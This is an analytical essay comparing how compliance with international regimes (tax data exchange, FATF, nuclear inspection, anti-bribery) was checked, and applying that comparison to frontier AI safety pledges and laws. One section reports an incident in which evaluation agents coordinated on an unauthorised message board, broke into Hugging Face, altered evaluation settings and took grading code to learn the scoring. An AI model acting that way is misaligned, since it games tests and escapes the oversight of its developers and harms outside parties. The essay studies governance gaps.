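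One case shows the reasoning behind such a move. After the French-Swiss treaty, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

To check whether the treaties caused the fall, the researchers ran the same test on deposits that banks hold with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found no effect. The evidence that money moved to other havens is less certain, because the shift no longer showed up once the researchers allowed for yearly changes in every country and every haven at once. The data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland, and count money in a Panamanian shell company as belonging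 to Panama, whoever owns the company.

Swiss figures give little evidence that people kept their accounts and started paying tax on them in response to new treaties. Europeans declared a growing share of the interest on their Swiss accounts from 2006 to 2011, but the share grew no faster in countries with a new treaty. In 2011 French residents declared only about a tenth of theirs.

In *Tax Evasion in New Disguise*, Menkhoff and Miethe (2017) used data up to 2017 and found a larger initial fall of 27.5 percent. But the effect faded over time, and treaties signed after 2010 had none. Menkhoff and Miethe suggest that evaders had learned to hide their money in ways the treaties did not cover.

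### How automatic exchange works

In 2014 the OECD, at the G20's request, wrote the Common Reporting Standard. It removes the need to know whom to ask about.

Suppose a dentist who lives in Denmark opens an account in Jersey. The bank must ask where she is resident for tax, record her tax number and date of birth, and check that her answers fit the other documents it holds. If she opens the account through a company that only holds investments, the bank must identify the people who control the company. Each year the bank gives Jersey's tax authority the account's balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales, and the authority sends the data to Denmark by 30 September. The Danish authority then matches the data to its own taxpayers and can compare what the bank reported with the dentist's tax return.

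Exchanges began in 2017. By 2022 the standard covered accounts worth about 12.6 trillion euros, according to Parrinello.

Under exchange on request, Jersey could meet its obligations in full in a year when nobody asked it anything. Automatic exchange requires it to make its banks collect the information, check that they do so, and send a file to every partner every year. If the file does not arrive, or half the entries have no tax number, Denmark will notice and can complain to Jersey or tell the Forum's reviewers. But Denmark still can't see an account that the bank left out.

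A single common standard also left evaders fewer places to move their money. Under the treaties, each haven had a reason to sign as few as possible, because it could attract money leaving havens that had signed more. Johannesen and Zucman had therefore recommended one comprehensive agreement.

American pressure on foreign banks prepared the way for automatic exchange. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, foreign banks must report their American customers or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Few international banks could afford that. To comply, banks had to build systems for finding American account holders. The OECD then drew heavily on the FATCA agreements when it designed its own standard. It is hard to say how much the United States contributed, since the European Commission was also pressing for automatic exchange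 and many governments needed revenue after the financial crisis.

### How much hidden wealth came to light

The first estimates again used bank deposits. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared havens with other countries from 2014 to 2017 and found that the standard reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5 percent. Menkhoff and Miethe found that the first reaction to automatic exchange resembled the reaction to the earlier treaties, and doubted that automatic exchange would do more to stop evasion than the treaties had.

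Both studies use data that end in 2017, the year exchanges started, so they mostly show how people prepared for the standard. Deposits are also a poor measure of the standard's success. If the Danish dentist leaves her money in Jersey and starts declaring it, the standard has worked but the deposit has not changed. If she withdraws the money to buy a flat in London, the deposit disappears but she may still be evading tax.

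Researchers from the EU Tax Observatory used data from the Danish tax administration to estimate that automatic exchange had closed about 70 percent of Denmark's offshore tax gap. The total amount of money offshore did not fall, but much less of it was hidden from the tax authorities.

This is the clearest case so far of a regime narrowing the gap between law and result, though it may not hold everywhere. Denmark has a capable tax administration that can use the data it receives, and Parrinello warns that other countries may see smaller gains. Parrinello also reports that havens disclose about 40 percent less wealth under the standard than they are estimated to hold. The standard's effect also depends on how strictly havens enforce the rules. A 2023 study found that it increased the return of money to its owners' home countries by up to 73 percent where enforcement was strong, but found no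 response where enforcement was weak.

Some poor countries get no data, partly because a country has to send information to receive it and many tax administrations cannot yet collect the data or keep them secure. Some members also choose not to share with developing countries. The Forum exempted developing countries without a financial centre from its original deadlines because of their limited capacity, but many of these countries also lose tax revenue to havens.

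### Separate ratings for law and practice

Like FATF, the Forum now rates laws and practice separately. For the legal rating, reviewers check whether a jurisdiction has the rules and agreements it needs to exchange data. For the practice rating, they check whether the jurisdiction makes its banks and other financial institutions report accurately and whether it sends the data properly.

The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) reports that 97 percent of 118 jurisdictions have their legal framework fully or substantially in place. Of the 108 rated on effectiveness in practice, 63 percent were "On Track". The table combines both sets of results for those 108.

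| Legal framework | On Track in practice | Partially Compliant | Non-Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 51 | 11 | 10 |
| In place but needs improvement | 17 | 8 | 10 |
| Not in place | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In practice, 71 percent of jurisdictions with complete laws were on track, compared with 49 percent of those whose laws needed improvement. But almost half of the non-compliant jurisdictions had complete laws, including the Bahamas, Belize and the Seychelles. The Bahamas was on track in sending data abroad but failed on collecting it at home. This was a common problem, as many of the weaker jurisdictions sent their files each year but did little to check whether the banks' reports were complete and accurate.

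The Forum has kept updating the legal assessments, but most of the ratings for practice date from 2022. At least six of the non-compliant jurisdictions have since fixed the legal gaps behind their rating.

In a second, more thorough round of reviews, assessors visit each jurisdiction for several days, meet officials and financial firms, and draw on annual feedback from its exchange partners. By the time of the 2025 report, they had made 91 of 99 visits, and the Forum planned to publish the new ratings in 2026.

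Governments have also begun to check their financial institutions more thoroughly. Auditors take a sample of accounts and compare the paperwork with what the institution reported. In the 99 jurisdictions, these checks found about 1.9 million accounts that institutions had reported wrongly or not at all for 2022. Governments have imposed more than 4,400 penalties. Governments reported these figures themselves, but a corrected account is a more direct result than a new compliance unit, because another country can now tax the income.

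Follow-up to reviews of exchange on request has also become stricter. In 2025 the Forum began tracking whether jurisdictions carry out its recommendations after a review. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) covers 39 of these jurisdictions.

### What still escapes

In data from 16 countries, companies held 3 percent of the accounts that banks reported but 48 percent of the wealth. About half of that wealth belonged to companies that counted as active businesses, whose owners the bank does not have to report. The customer tells the bank whether the company is active, and a bank that wants to keep the customer has little reason to question the answer. Even for companies that only hold investments, Denmark and Britain could match just 60 percent to their true owners, so the standard for automatic exchange is undermined by the same weak ownership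 rules as the fight against money laundering.

The Isle of Man has the top rating for both law and practice. Yet leaked records from a bank there showed that the bank did not itself report 81 percent of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The standard let it leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and other firms that managed the money. Some clients controlled the firm and so in effect reported on themselves. Parrinello recommends making banks report every account they hold. Otherwise a jurisdiction can enforce the rules well and still let some bank customers avoid them.

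Other evaders bought assets that the standard does not cover. Roughly $45 billion, about 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property. Governments have since agreed on similar systems for property and crypto-assets, but far fewer have joined these than exchange bank account data.

People can also evade the system by buying citizenship, which some countries sell for as little as $100,000. A Swede who does so can present himself to a bank as a resident of his new country, and the bank may send his data there instead of to Sweden. After countries began selling passports, deposits in tax havens in the name of their residents rose by about 50 percent, which suggests that people bought passports partly for this purpose.

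The largest gap is the United States, which has the world's biggest financial centre and has not joined the standard. Under its FATCA agreements it receives data on Americans' accounts abroad, but it sends back much less about foreigners' accounts in America, omitting details such as their balances and who is behind a company that holds an account. Casi and colleagues found that the United States became an attractive place for foreign deposits after the standard came in. A foreigner can hold such an account through an American company that no longer has to report its owner. Other governments have no equivalent of FATCA to use against American banks, because their own banks depend far more on access to the United States.

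## AI safety commitments so far: what was adopted and what was done

FATF, the IAEA and the OECD all send people to check what governments tell them. Nobody does this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and as of December 2026 no binding international AI safety regime with inspections exists. The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers AI systems in general and creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

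What exists is a mixture of company pledges, a questionnaire, a network of government testers and one regional law.

| Commitment | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments by companies, May 2024 | No official body; researchers and campaigners keep count | Bad publicity |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | The OECD publishes companies' answers for anyone to read | Bad publicity |
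| Network of national AI institutes | Institutes test models, mostly by agreement with developers | The developer decides what to do |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines or restricted access to the EU market under the Act |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No agreed penalty |

### What the commitments ask for

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They promised to assess the risks of their models and to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. The law firm Freshfields noted that the thresholds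 were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions.

The G7's Hiroshima framework includes a long questionnaire for companies to fill in on seven areas of safety and governance. The questionnaire resembles the self-report at the start of an OECD peer review, but no visit or debate follows. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tracked nine leading developers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

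Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, and these institutes work together in a network. They have jointly tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on how to run automated tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most active, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

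The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents to the AI Office, though it does not require an outside tester. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The code of practice details how a developer can meet the Act's requirements, but it binds only companies that sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

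Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised both outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it will be hard to tell when one of them has broken its promises. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

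### Did companies do what they promised?

The most detailed comparison of promises with conduct covers an older set of pledges, the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. The researchers searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where the documents showed that it had done what it promised.

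The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers in a trained model that a thief would need to run a copy of it. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 of the 16 got zero.

A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and describing their security in detail may help thieves. Some signatories also barely develop their own models. High scores warrant similar caution, since they rest entirely on what companies wrote about themselves.

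The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and they might have done the same work without being asked. Downs and his colleagues raised this problem about treaties that require little. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a progress report six months after making such commitments.

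The latest tracking of the Seoul commitments, by the Future of Life Institute, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed, and five of those had published a safety framework. The other two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had still not done so more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. Of all 20 signatories, eight had no framework in November 2025. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes more limited documents from two signatories, a summary of existing practices from IBM and a framework from Samsung for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

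Publishing a framework is the Seoul promise that is easiest for companies to keep and for outsiders to check. It is much harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. The institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but it relies on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

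AI companies have retreated most from their most demanding promise, which was to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of pausing, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. A company can reasonably argue that a less careful rival will take the lead if it stops alone, but it could have made that argument before it signed.

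The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several members of the institute's grading panel share its worries. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download. These are good reasons to treat the grades as opinion, but anyone can check how a pledge has changed by comparing the old and new versions.

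*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' AI safety frameworks. Twelve developers had published frameworks, the same number as a year earlier. Zhu collected every public version that could still be found and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Of the traced changes, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each material change. Under a strict test, the account has to make clear what kind of commitment changed and in which direction, and 64 percent of the changes failed. Under a lenient test, the account only has to mention that kind of commitment, and 30 percent failed. By the strict test, companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Decoupling would explain this difference better than mere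 carelessness, which would not explain it, because an organisation has more reason to keep quiet about unfavourable changes.

Companies vary greatly in how they disclose policy revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its main policy since version 2.2, showing each change in the text. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions.

The 75 percent figure may be somewhat too high because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. A Claude AI model did the first round of coding, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the codes individually, but no second person coded the changes independently.

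### Governments that test but cannot compel

Schwab and colleagues looked for a similar gap in national rules. They examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own, so the United States and China are not in the sample. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 and found 382 provisions that deal with general-purpose AI in some way, only 22 percent of them in binding law.

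The table shows the 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them. The categories overlap.

| Provisions on evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| Let those who build or use AI assess themselves | 90 |
| Allow an independent third party to assess | 30 |
| Give a national authority the job of evaluating | 30 |
| Create institutes, programmes or toolkits and oblige nobody | 23 |
| Are in binding law | 6 |

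Only two of the six binding provisions apply to companies that build models, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, although the study's own summary includes only the EU's. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. If the British institute finds that a model is dangerous, it can publish the result or talk to the developer, but it cannot order a change.

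Building a testing body before imposing duties can be sensible, because a government that cannot measure a danger will write poor rules about it. Chayes and Chayes would see these institutes as a necessary investment in capacity. But a government that wants to look active without upsetting companies could also start with a testing body. Its documents would be identical, so the two motives can be told apart by whether the government imposes duties once the institute is working.

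The mapping covers texts, not how people act on them, and in some places soft rules have real force. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In both cases the authority controls something the firm needs, such as government contracts or permission to operate. Most governments in the sample have no comparable power over a model developer in California.

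### An index of countries: documents or actions?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, was a first attempt to compare countries' preparations. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August, but does not rank them or give them overall scores. Researchers in Beijing wrote it with a co-lead from Cambridge, and several Chinese technology companies contributed or commented.

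For each indicator, the assessors answered a set of yes-or-no questions and placed the country in one of five tiers. They describe countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements". The appendix gives the conditions for every tier, so readers can see which conditions require only documents and which require evidence that officials acted.

| Indicator | Enough for the second-highest tier | Countries in the top two tiers |
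|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | National AI standards, a seat on the international standards committee and a published plan | About two-thirds |
| Disclosing safety information | A disclosure law, a domestic company that has signed a safety pledge and official guidance | Over 40% |
| Laws and policies | An AI rule, or even a bill before parliament, and an investigation or penalty over a specific product | Over half |
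| Reporting incidents | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of officials handling an incident | About a quarter |
| Controlling deployment | Rules for approving and stopping AI systems, and a record of officials suspending, withdrawing or restricting one | About a fifth |

A country can meet the first two sets of conditions with documents alone. On disclosure, a company's signature on a pledge counts towards the second-highest tier whether or not the company keeps it. Only the highest tier requires companies to report whether they have kept their pledges, and the companies write those reports themselves.

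The other three indicators require action, and countries do noticeably worse on two of them. The exception is the indicator for laws and policies, perhaps because that test is easy to pass. The assessors count decisions by privacy, consumer and competition authorities, so a fine over a chatbot's handling of personal data would qualify even if the government had never examined dangerous capabilities.

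The index therefore avoids the worst mistake of FATF's early evaluations, which mostly examined laws and not how countries applied them. But one record of an action is often enough for credit, whereas FATF asks whether a country's cases are in proportion to its risks. The index also combines laws and actions in a single tier, as FATF's grades did before 2013, so readers need the appendix to separate them. No indicator measures whether AI systems in the country have become safer.

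### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

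OpenAI has described another failure inside its own systems, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). The company says that on 19 July five agents drew on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Few companies looked better prepared on paper than OpenAI. It had published a safety framework, signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. It had the best score on the White House commitments, and weeks before the attack it ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment category. But none of the 30 questions in the White House study covered whether a test environment could contain the models inside it. OpenAI had also told the institute that it had no written requirement to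 notify any outside body of a serious incident.

It is unclear from the public evidence whether OpenAI neglected its own procedures or followed procedures that were too weak. Stricter enforcement would help if the company neglected them, but if they were too weak, an auditor could have found it fully compliant the day before the attack. Other testers had similar trouble that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs, and Anthropic also reported agents acting against real systems. This suggests that the usual containment methods were inadequate for the newest models, even where testers were careful.

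Outside researchers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. The company says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it has since extended that monitoring.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If a court agrees, the ruling will give companies a reason to care about actual containment, which no voluntary pledge has done. California's law on frontier AI also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the events in its definition involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Developers may therefore not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

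In Europe the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The exemption is meant to let scientists work on a model before it goes on sale without first satisfying a regulator. The argument for applying it is that the agents were in an evaluation, not a product. The counterargument is that the exemption assumes the research stays in the laboratory, and the agents reached Hugging Face, an outside company with users.

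The Commission seems inclined to test the point. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the lawyers are right, the only law with large fines will not cover the stage at which these agents escaped.

### The case for soft commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments did not claim that the pledges would be enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise at Seoul to halt dangerous models but said that governments would have to follow with formal rules. The pledges were a way to start quickly while nobody yet knew what good rules would look like.

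Some of the hoped-for changes have happened. Before the Seoul summit, only a few developers had a written policy on catastrophic risks. By November 2025 at least 12 had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks tend to cover the same dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, which makes it easier to compare companies and agree on tests. Writing or updating a framework also requires a company to employ people who run evaluations, so it already has that staff when a regulator begins oversight.

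The EU and California have also adopted rules on safety frameworks. Signatories of the EU's code must maintain a framework and send the AI Office every update. California law now requires large developers to publish one, and to publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. Both made a voluntary practice a duty in little more than a year, and the ozone treaties grew from a similarly modest start.

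The comparison fails in one respect, because each step in the ozone treaties required more than the last, whereas the frameworks gained legal force while companies were removing commitments from them. The new laws set few requirements for how strict a framework must be. A company can weaken its framework, publish the new version on time with a justification, and still comply with California's rule. Neither California nor the EU requires a company to list what it changed.

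Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with these laws and publishes an itemised record of changes to it. The record describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its website. Zhu found that readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check it against the earlier texts.

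## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these fields, governments and companies produced the required laws or documents sooner than they achieved the intended results. The table compares the cases. "Undeclared conduct" means relevant activity that the state or company under review had not reported.

| Case | What was checked | By whom | Search for undeclared conduct | Cost of failure | Results |
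|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF evaluations | Laws and, since 2013, effectiveness | Experts from other countries | Little | Bad rating, sometimes the grey list | Better laws, more laundering cases, no measured fall in other crime |
| Company ownership | Laws and access to owners' names | FATF assessors | None by FATF; academics posed as customers | Usually a bad rating | Few countries effective; US register mostly abandoned |
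| Iraq before 1991 | Declared nuclear material | IAEA inspectors | None | None while the breach stayed hidden | Declared uranium stayed in place; secret programme grew |
| North Korea and Iran | Declared material and suspicious sites | IAEA inspectors | Yes, where the state gave access | Sanctions, often years late; for Iran, also war | Delays, then a North Korean bomb and lost sight of Iran's uranium |
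| Foreign bribery | Laws and prosecutions | Officials from other parties | Some, through companies and campaigners | Critical report, repeat review | 16 of 46 parties with no sanctions; some evidence of fewer bribes |
| Tax data on request | Treaties and replies to requests | Officials from other members | None | Threat of sanctions in 2009 | Most hidden money stayed hidden or moved |
| Automatic tax data | Laws, data sent and banks' reporting | Officials from other members; tax offices | Some, through audits of accounts | Bad rating, complaints from partners | About 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap closed |
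| Frontier AI | Pledges and published frameworks | Mostly researchers and campaigners | Very little | Mostly bad publicity; fines possible in the EU | No agreed measure of safety; many promises weakened |

Automatic exchange is the only case with a large, well-measured improvement, and that measurement comes from one country with a capable tax office. Unlike in the other cases, banks supply the information, it arrives every year, and the government that receives it can collect the missing tax. With only one such success, we cannot tell which of these features mattered most.

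### Five explanations for the gap

Reviewers may have measured laws because a statute is easier to check than what people do. FATF's evaluations before 2013 fit this explanation best. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared FATF's legal ratings from that period with the replies of 1,639 company-formation firms in 176 countries to emails like those in the shell-company experiment. A country's rating on the rule that such firms must identify their customers did not predict whether they asked for identification. It could hardly have predicted much, because assessors had given 70 percent of countries the lowest grade. Ratings on company ownership varied more and did predict whether firms asked, but they explained less than 4 percent of the variation between firms.

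Iraq differs from the other cases because inspectors there checked the uranium itself and still missed the weapons programme. Measuring results does not close the gap between compliance on paper and effectiveness in practice either. The OECD's reviewers have asked about bribery prosecutions since 2010, but many countries still have none.

Countries that belong only to FATF's regional bodies passed 14 percent of their effectiveness ratings in FATF's 2022 stocktake, and a lack of capacity best explains their results. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that wealth and population were the main predictors of a country's ratings. Countries with twice the income per person tended to score 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on a four-point scale, perhaps because much of the cost of an anti-money-laundering system is fixed. In *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints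 in FATF Evaluations*, Federici argues that FATF gives such constraints too little weight. He finds that its reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico treated domestic constraints as background when they should have been treated as causes of poor results.

Capacity does not explain what happened to the American company register, which the Treasury built and then closed to nearly all the companies it covered. It also does little to explain how formation firms behaved. Among firms that replied to Allred and colleagues, 36 percent in tax havens fell short of full compliance, compared with 51 percent in OECD countries and 56 percent in developing countries. As a share of all emails, including unanswered ones, the figures are 24 percent for tax havens, 27 percent for OECD countries and 25 percent for developing countries. Developing countries thus did worse than OECD countries among firms that replied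 but slightly better across all emails, while tax havens did best on both measures.

On foreign bribery, members gained from sparing their own exporters. They can also gain by going easy on each other as reviewers. *The authority of peer reviews among states* (Jongen, 2018) draws on 45 interviews and 272 survey responses from officials involved in three anti-corruption reviews, run by the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations. Several delegates admitted being lenient towards neighbours or countries with similar legal systems. Delegates also had a reason to oppose tough recommendations to any country, because a recommendation to one becomes a standard for later reviews, including their own. But delegates whose countries had already received a recommendation tried to make sure that others received it too.

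Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the failure to keep funds from terrorists. Almost every government wants to do this, yet fewer than a third of FATF's members passed that outcome in the 2022 stocktake.

Iraq is the clearest case of reviewers who saw only what the state showed them. Among peer reviews, the United Nations' review of corruption laws comes closest to this. Country visits are optional. The state supplies the information, decides which outsiders the reviewers may consult, and must agree to the final report. One UN official told Jongen that reviewers were "at the mercy of the state party under review". On a scale from 1 to 4, officials rated the accuracy of the UN's reviews at 2.68, compared with 2.96 for the OECD's and 3.07 for the Council of Europe's. The difference is modest, and the survey measured what officials believed and did not check the reports against the facts.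 The UNCAC Coalition says that the OECD's, the Council of Europe's and FATF's reviews also still have weaknesses in public access to information and civil society participation.

North Korea is an exception, because inspectors found evidence in nuclear waste that contradicted what the government had told them. The case is the best example of a finding without consequences, since the UN imposed sanctions only after North Korea had tested a bomb.

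After facing consequences, Türkiye completed its action plan and left the grey list, but it still failed most of the outcomes in its next evaluation. The G20's threat against tax havens in 2009 likewise produced treaties without exposing most of the hidden money. In both cases, the pressure got governments to act, but it targeted steps they could take without achieving the intended result.

These explanations often overlap. In Iraq, for example, inspectors had a limited view partly because other governments wanted to protect their own nuclear industries.

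### Capacity or enforcement?

Chayes and Chayes expected failures to be concentrated in poor countries and to decrease with help and time. The gap in ratings between rich and poor countries supports them, as do officials' ratings of the UN's corruption review. According to Jongen, African officials rated the review's ability to identify and support requests for technical help at 3.31 out of 4, while Western Europeans rated it 2.46. A review that puts little pressure on governments can still help those that want to improve. However, none of the cases clearly shows a poor country getting better results after receiving help and before facing any threat. South Africa, for example, received expert advice while it was on the grey list.

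The failures of capable states support the argument of Downs and his colleagues. The United States could have kept its company register, and rich exporting countries could have prosecuted more bribery. Allred and colleagues suggest that company formation firms in tax havens behave better partly because governments there are weak internationally and depend on the business, so a FATF blacklisting is especially dangerous for those governments. A listing would be much less dangerous for the United States.

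The timing of reforms also suggests that outside pressure matters. FATF evaluates countries mostly in the same order as in the previous round, so Fracassi and colleagues could compare each evaluated country with five similar countries not under evaluation at the time. Detected money laundering cases rose by 31 percent more in the evaluated countries. Legal ratings also improved mostly during the three years between an evaluation and its follow-up, and less than 15 percent of the improvement came in the seven or so years between assessments. A gradual growth in capacity would probably have produced steadier progress, although FATF's changes to its standard between rounds may hide some gradual progress.

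The rise in detected cases is a problem for a strict version of the enforcement view, since most evaluations end with a published report and no formal punishment. But governments knew that a bad report could put them on the grey list, so the rise doesn't show what exposure would achieve by itself.

In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes also argued that likely discovery can deter cheating without any sanction, because it reduces the cheater's expected gain. This helps explain why automatic exchange did better than nuclear inspection. Once the Danish tax office knows about an account in Jersey, it can tax the income, and the owner loses the benefit of hiding it. North Korea, by contrast, still had its undeclared plutonium after inspectors discovered it. But discovery is enough in the tax case only because Denmark already has courts and tax collectors that can make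 the owner pay. Automatic exchange also followed American financial threats against foreign banks.

On balance, capacity explains much of the difference between rich and poor countries, while weak enforcement better explains why capable states fail. Most countries with leading AI companies are capable states, though even their governments may lack the expertise to test the newest models.

### What the comparison cannot establish

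There are only a few cases, and most are well known because something went wrong. When a government decides not to start a secret weapons programme because it fears inspectors, or a company decides not to pay a bribe, the decision leaves no record. A list of famous cases therefore tends to make international checks look less useful than they are.

Downs and colleagues' objection about compliance records applies here too. Governments were willing to accept the existing regimes, so their records may not show what would happen under a much more demanding one.

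In some fields, nobody can count the harm that peer review is meant to reduce. Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable effect of FATF's evaluations on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the following four years. They warn that this does not prove the evaluations had no effect. The crime data are poor, and four years may be too short. Better detection can also raise recorded crime while deterrence reduces actual crime. If criminals can launder their money in a country with weaker rules, crime at home may continue even when local banks do their job.

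The cases are also linked. Weak rules on company ownership damage both the fight against money laundering and the exchange of tax data. The United States appears in almost every case: it was the main enforcer of the bribery rules until 2025, it left the Iran deal, and it is the largest financial centre outside automatic exchange. In Jongen's interviews, delegates complained that American influence in the OECD's bribery group was disproportionate, but some also said that it helped the group put pressure on laggards. A change in US policy can therefore weaken several regimes at once, so failures that look separate could have the same cause.

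### How AI resembles the older fields, and how it differs

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear technology in how few states matter and how much harm is possible. Of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute tracked in 2026, eight belonged to American or Chinese companies. An agreement that left out either country would miss a large part of frontier AI development, just as the automatic exchange of tax information misses a large part of its target without the United States.

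Nuclear inspectors have a material to measure and an agreed amount that matters, but AI has no equivalent unit. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector could find nothing missing and still not know whether someone had taken a copy.

AI safety, like foreign bribery, mostly concerns the conduct of private companies, and a government may hesitate to restrain its own companies while foreign competitors remain unrestrained. But there are far fewer frontier developers than exporters, so reviewers could examine each one. Governments may also have more reason to act on AI safety than on bribery, because an AI accident could hurt their own citizens.

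In tax, as in AI, private firms hold most of the information that governments need. A bank reports on its customers, and each customer's home country can compare the report with a tax return. An AI developer reports on itself from its own test records, and there is usually no second set of records to check them against. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, much as researchers posed as customers when they wrote to company-formation firms. They cannot do this with a model that a company uses only internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI.

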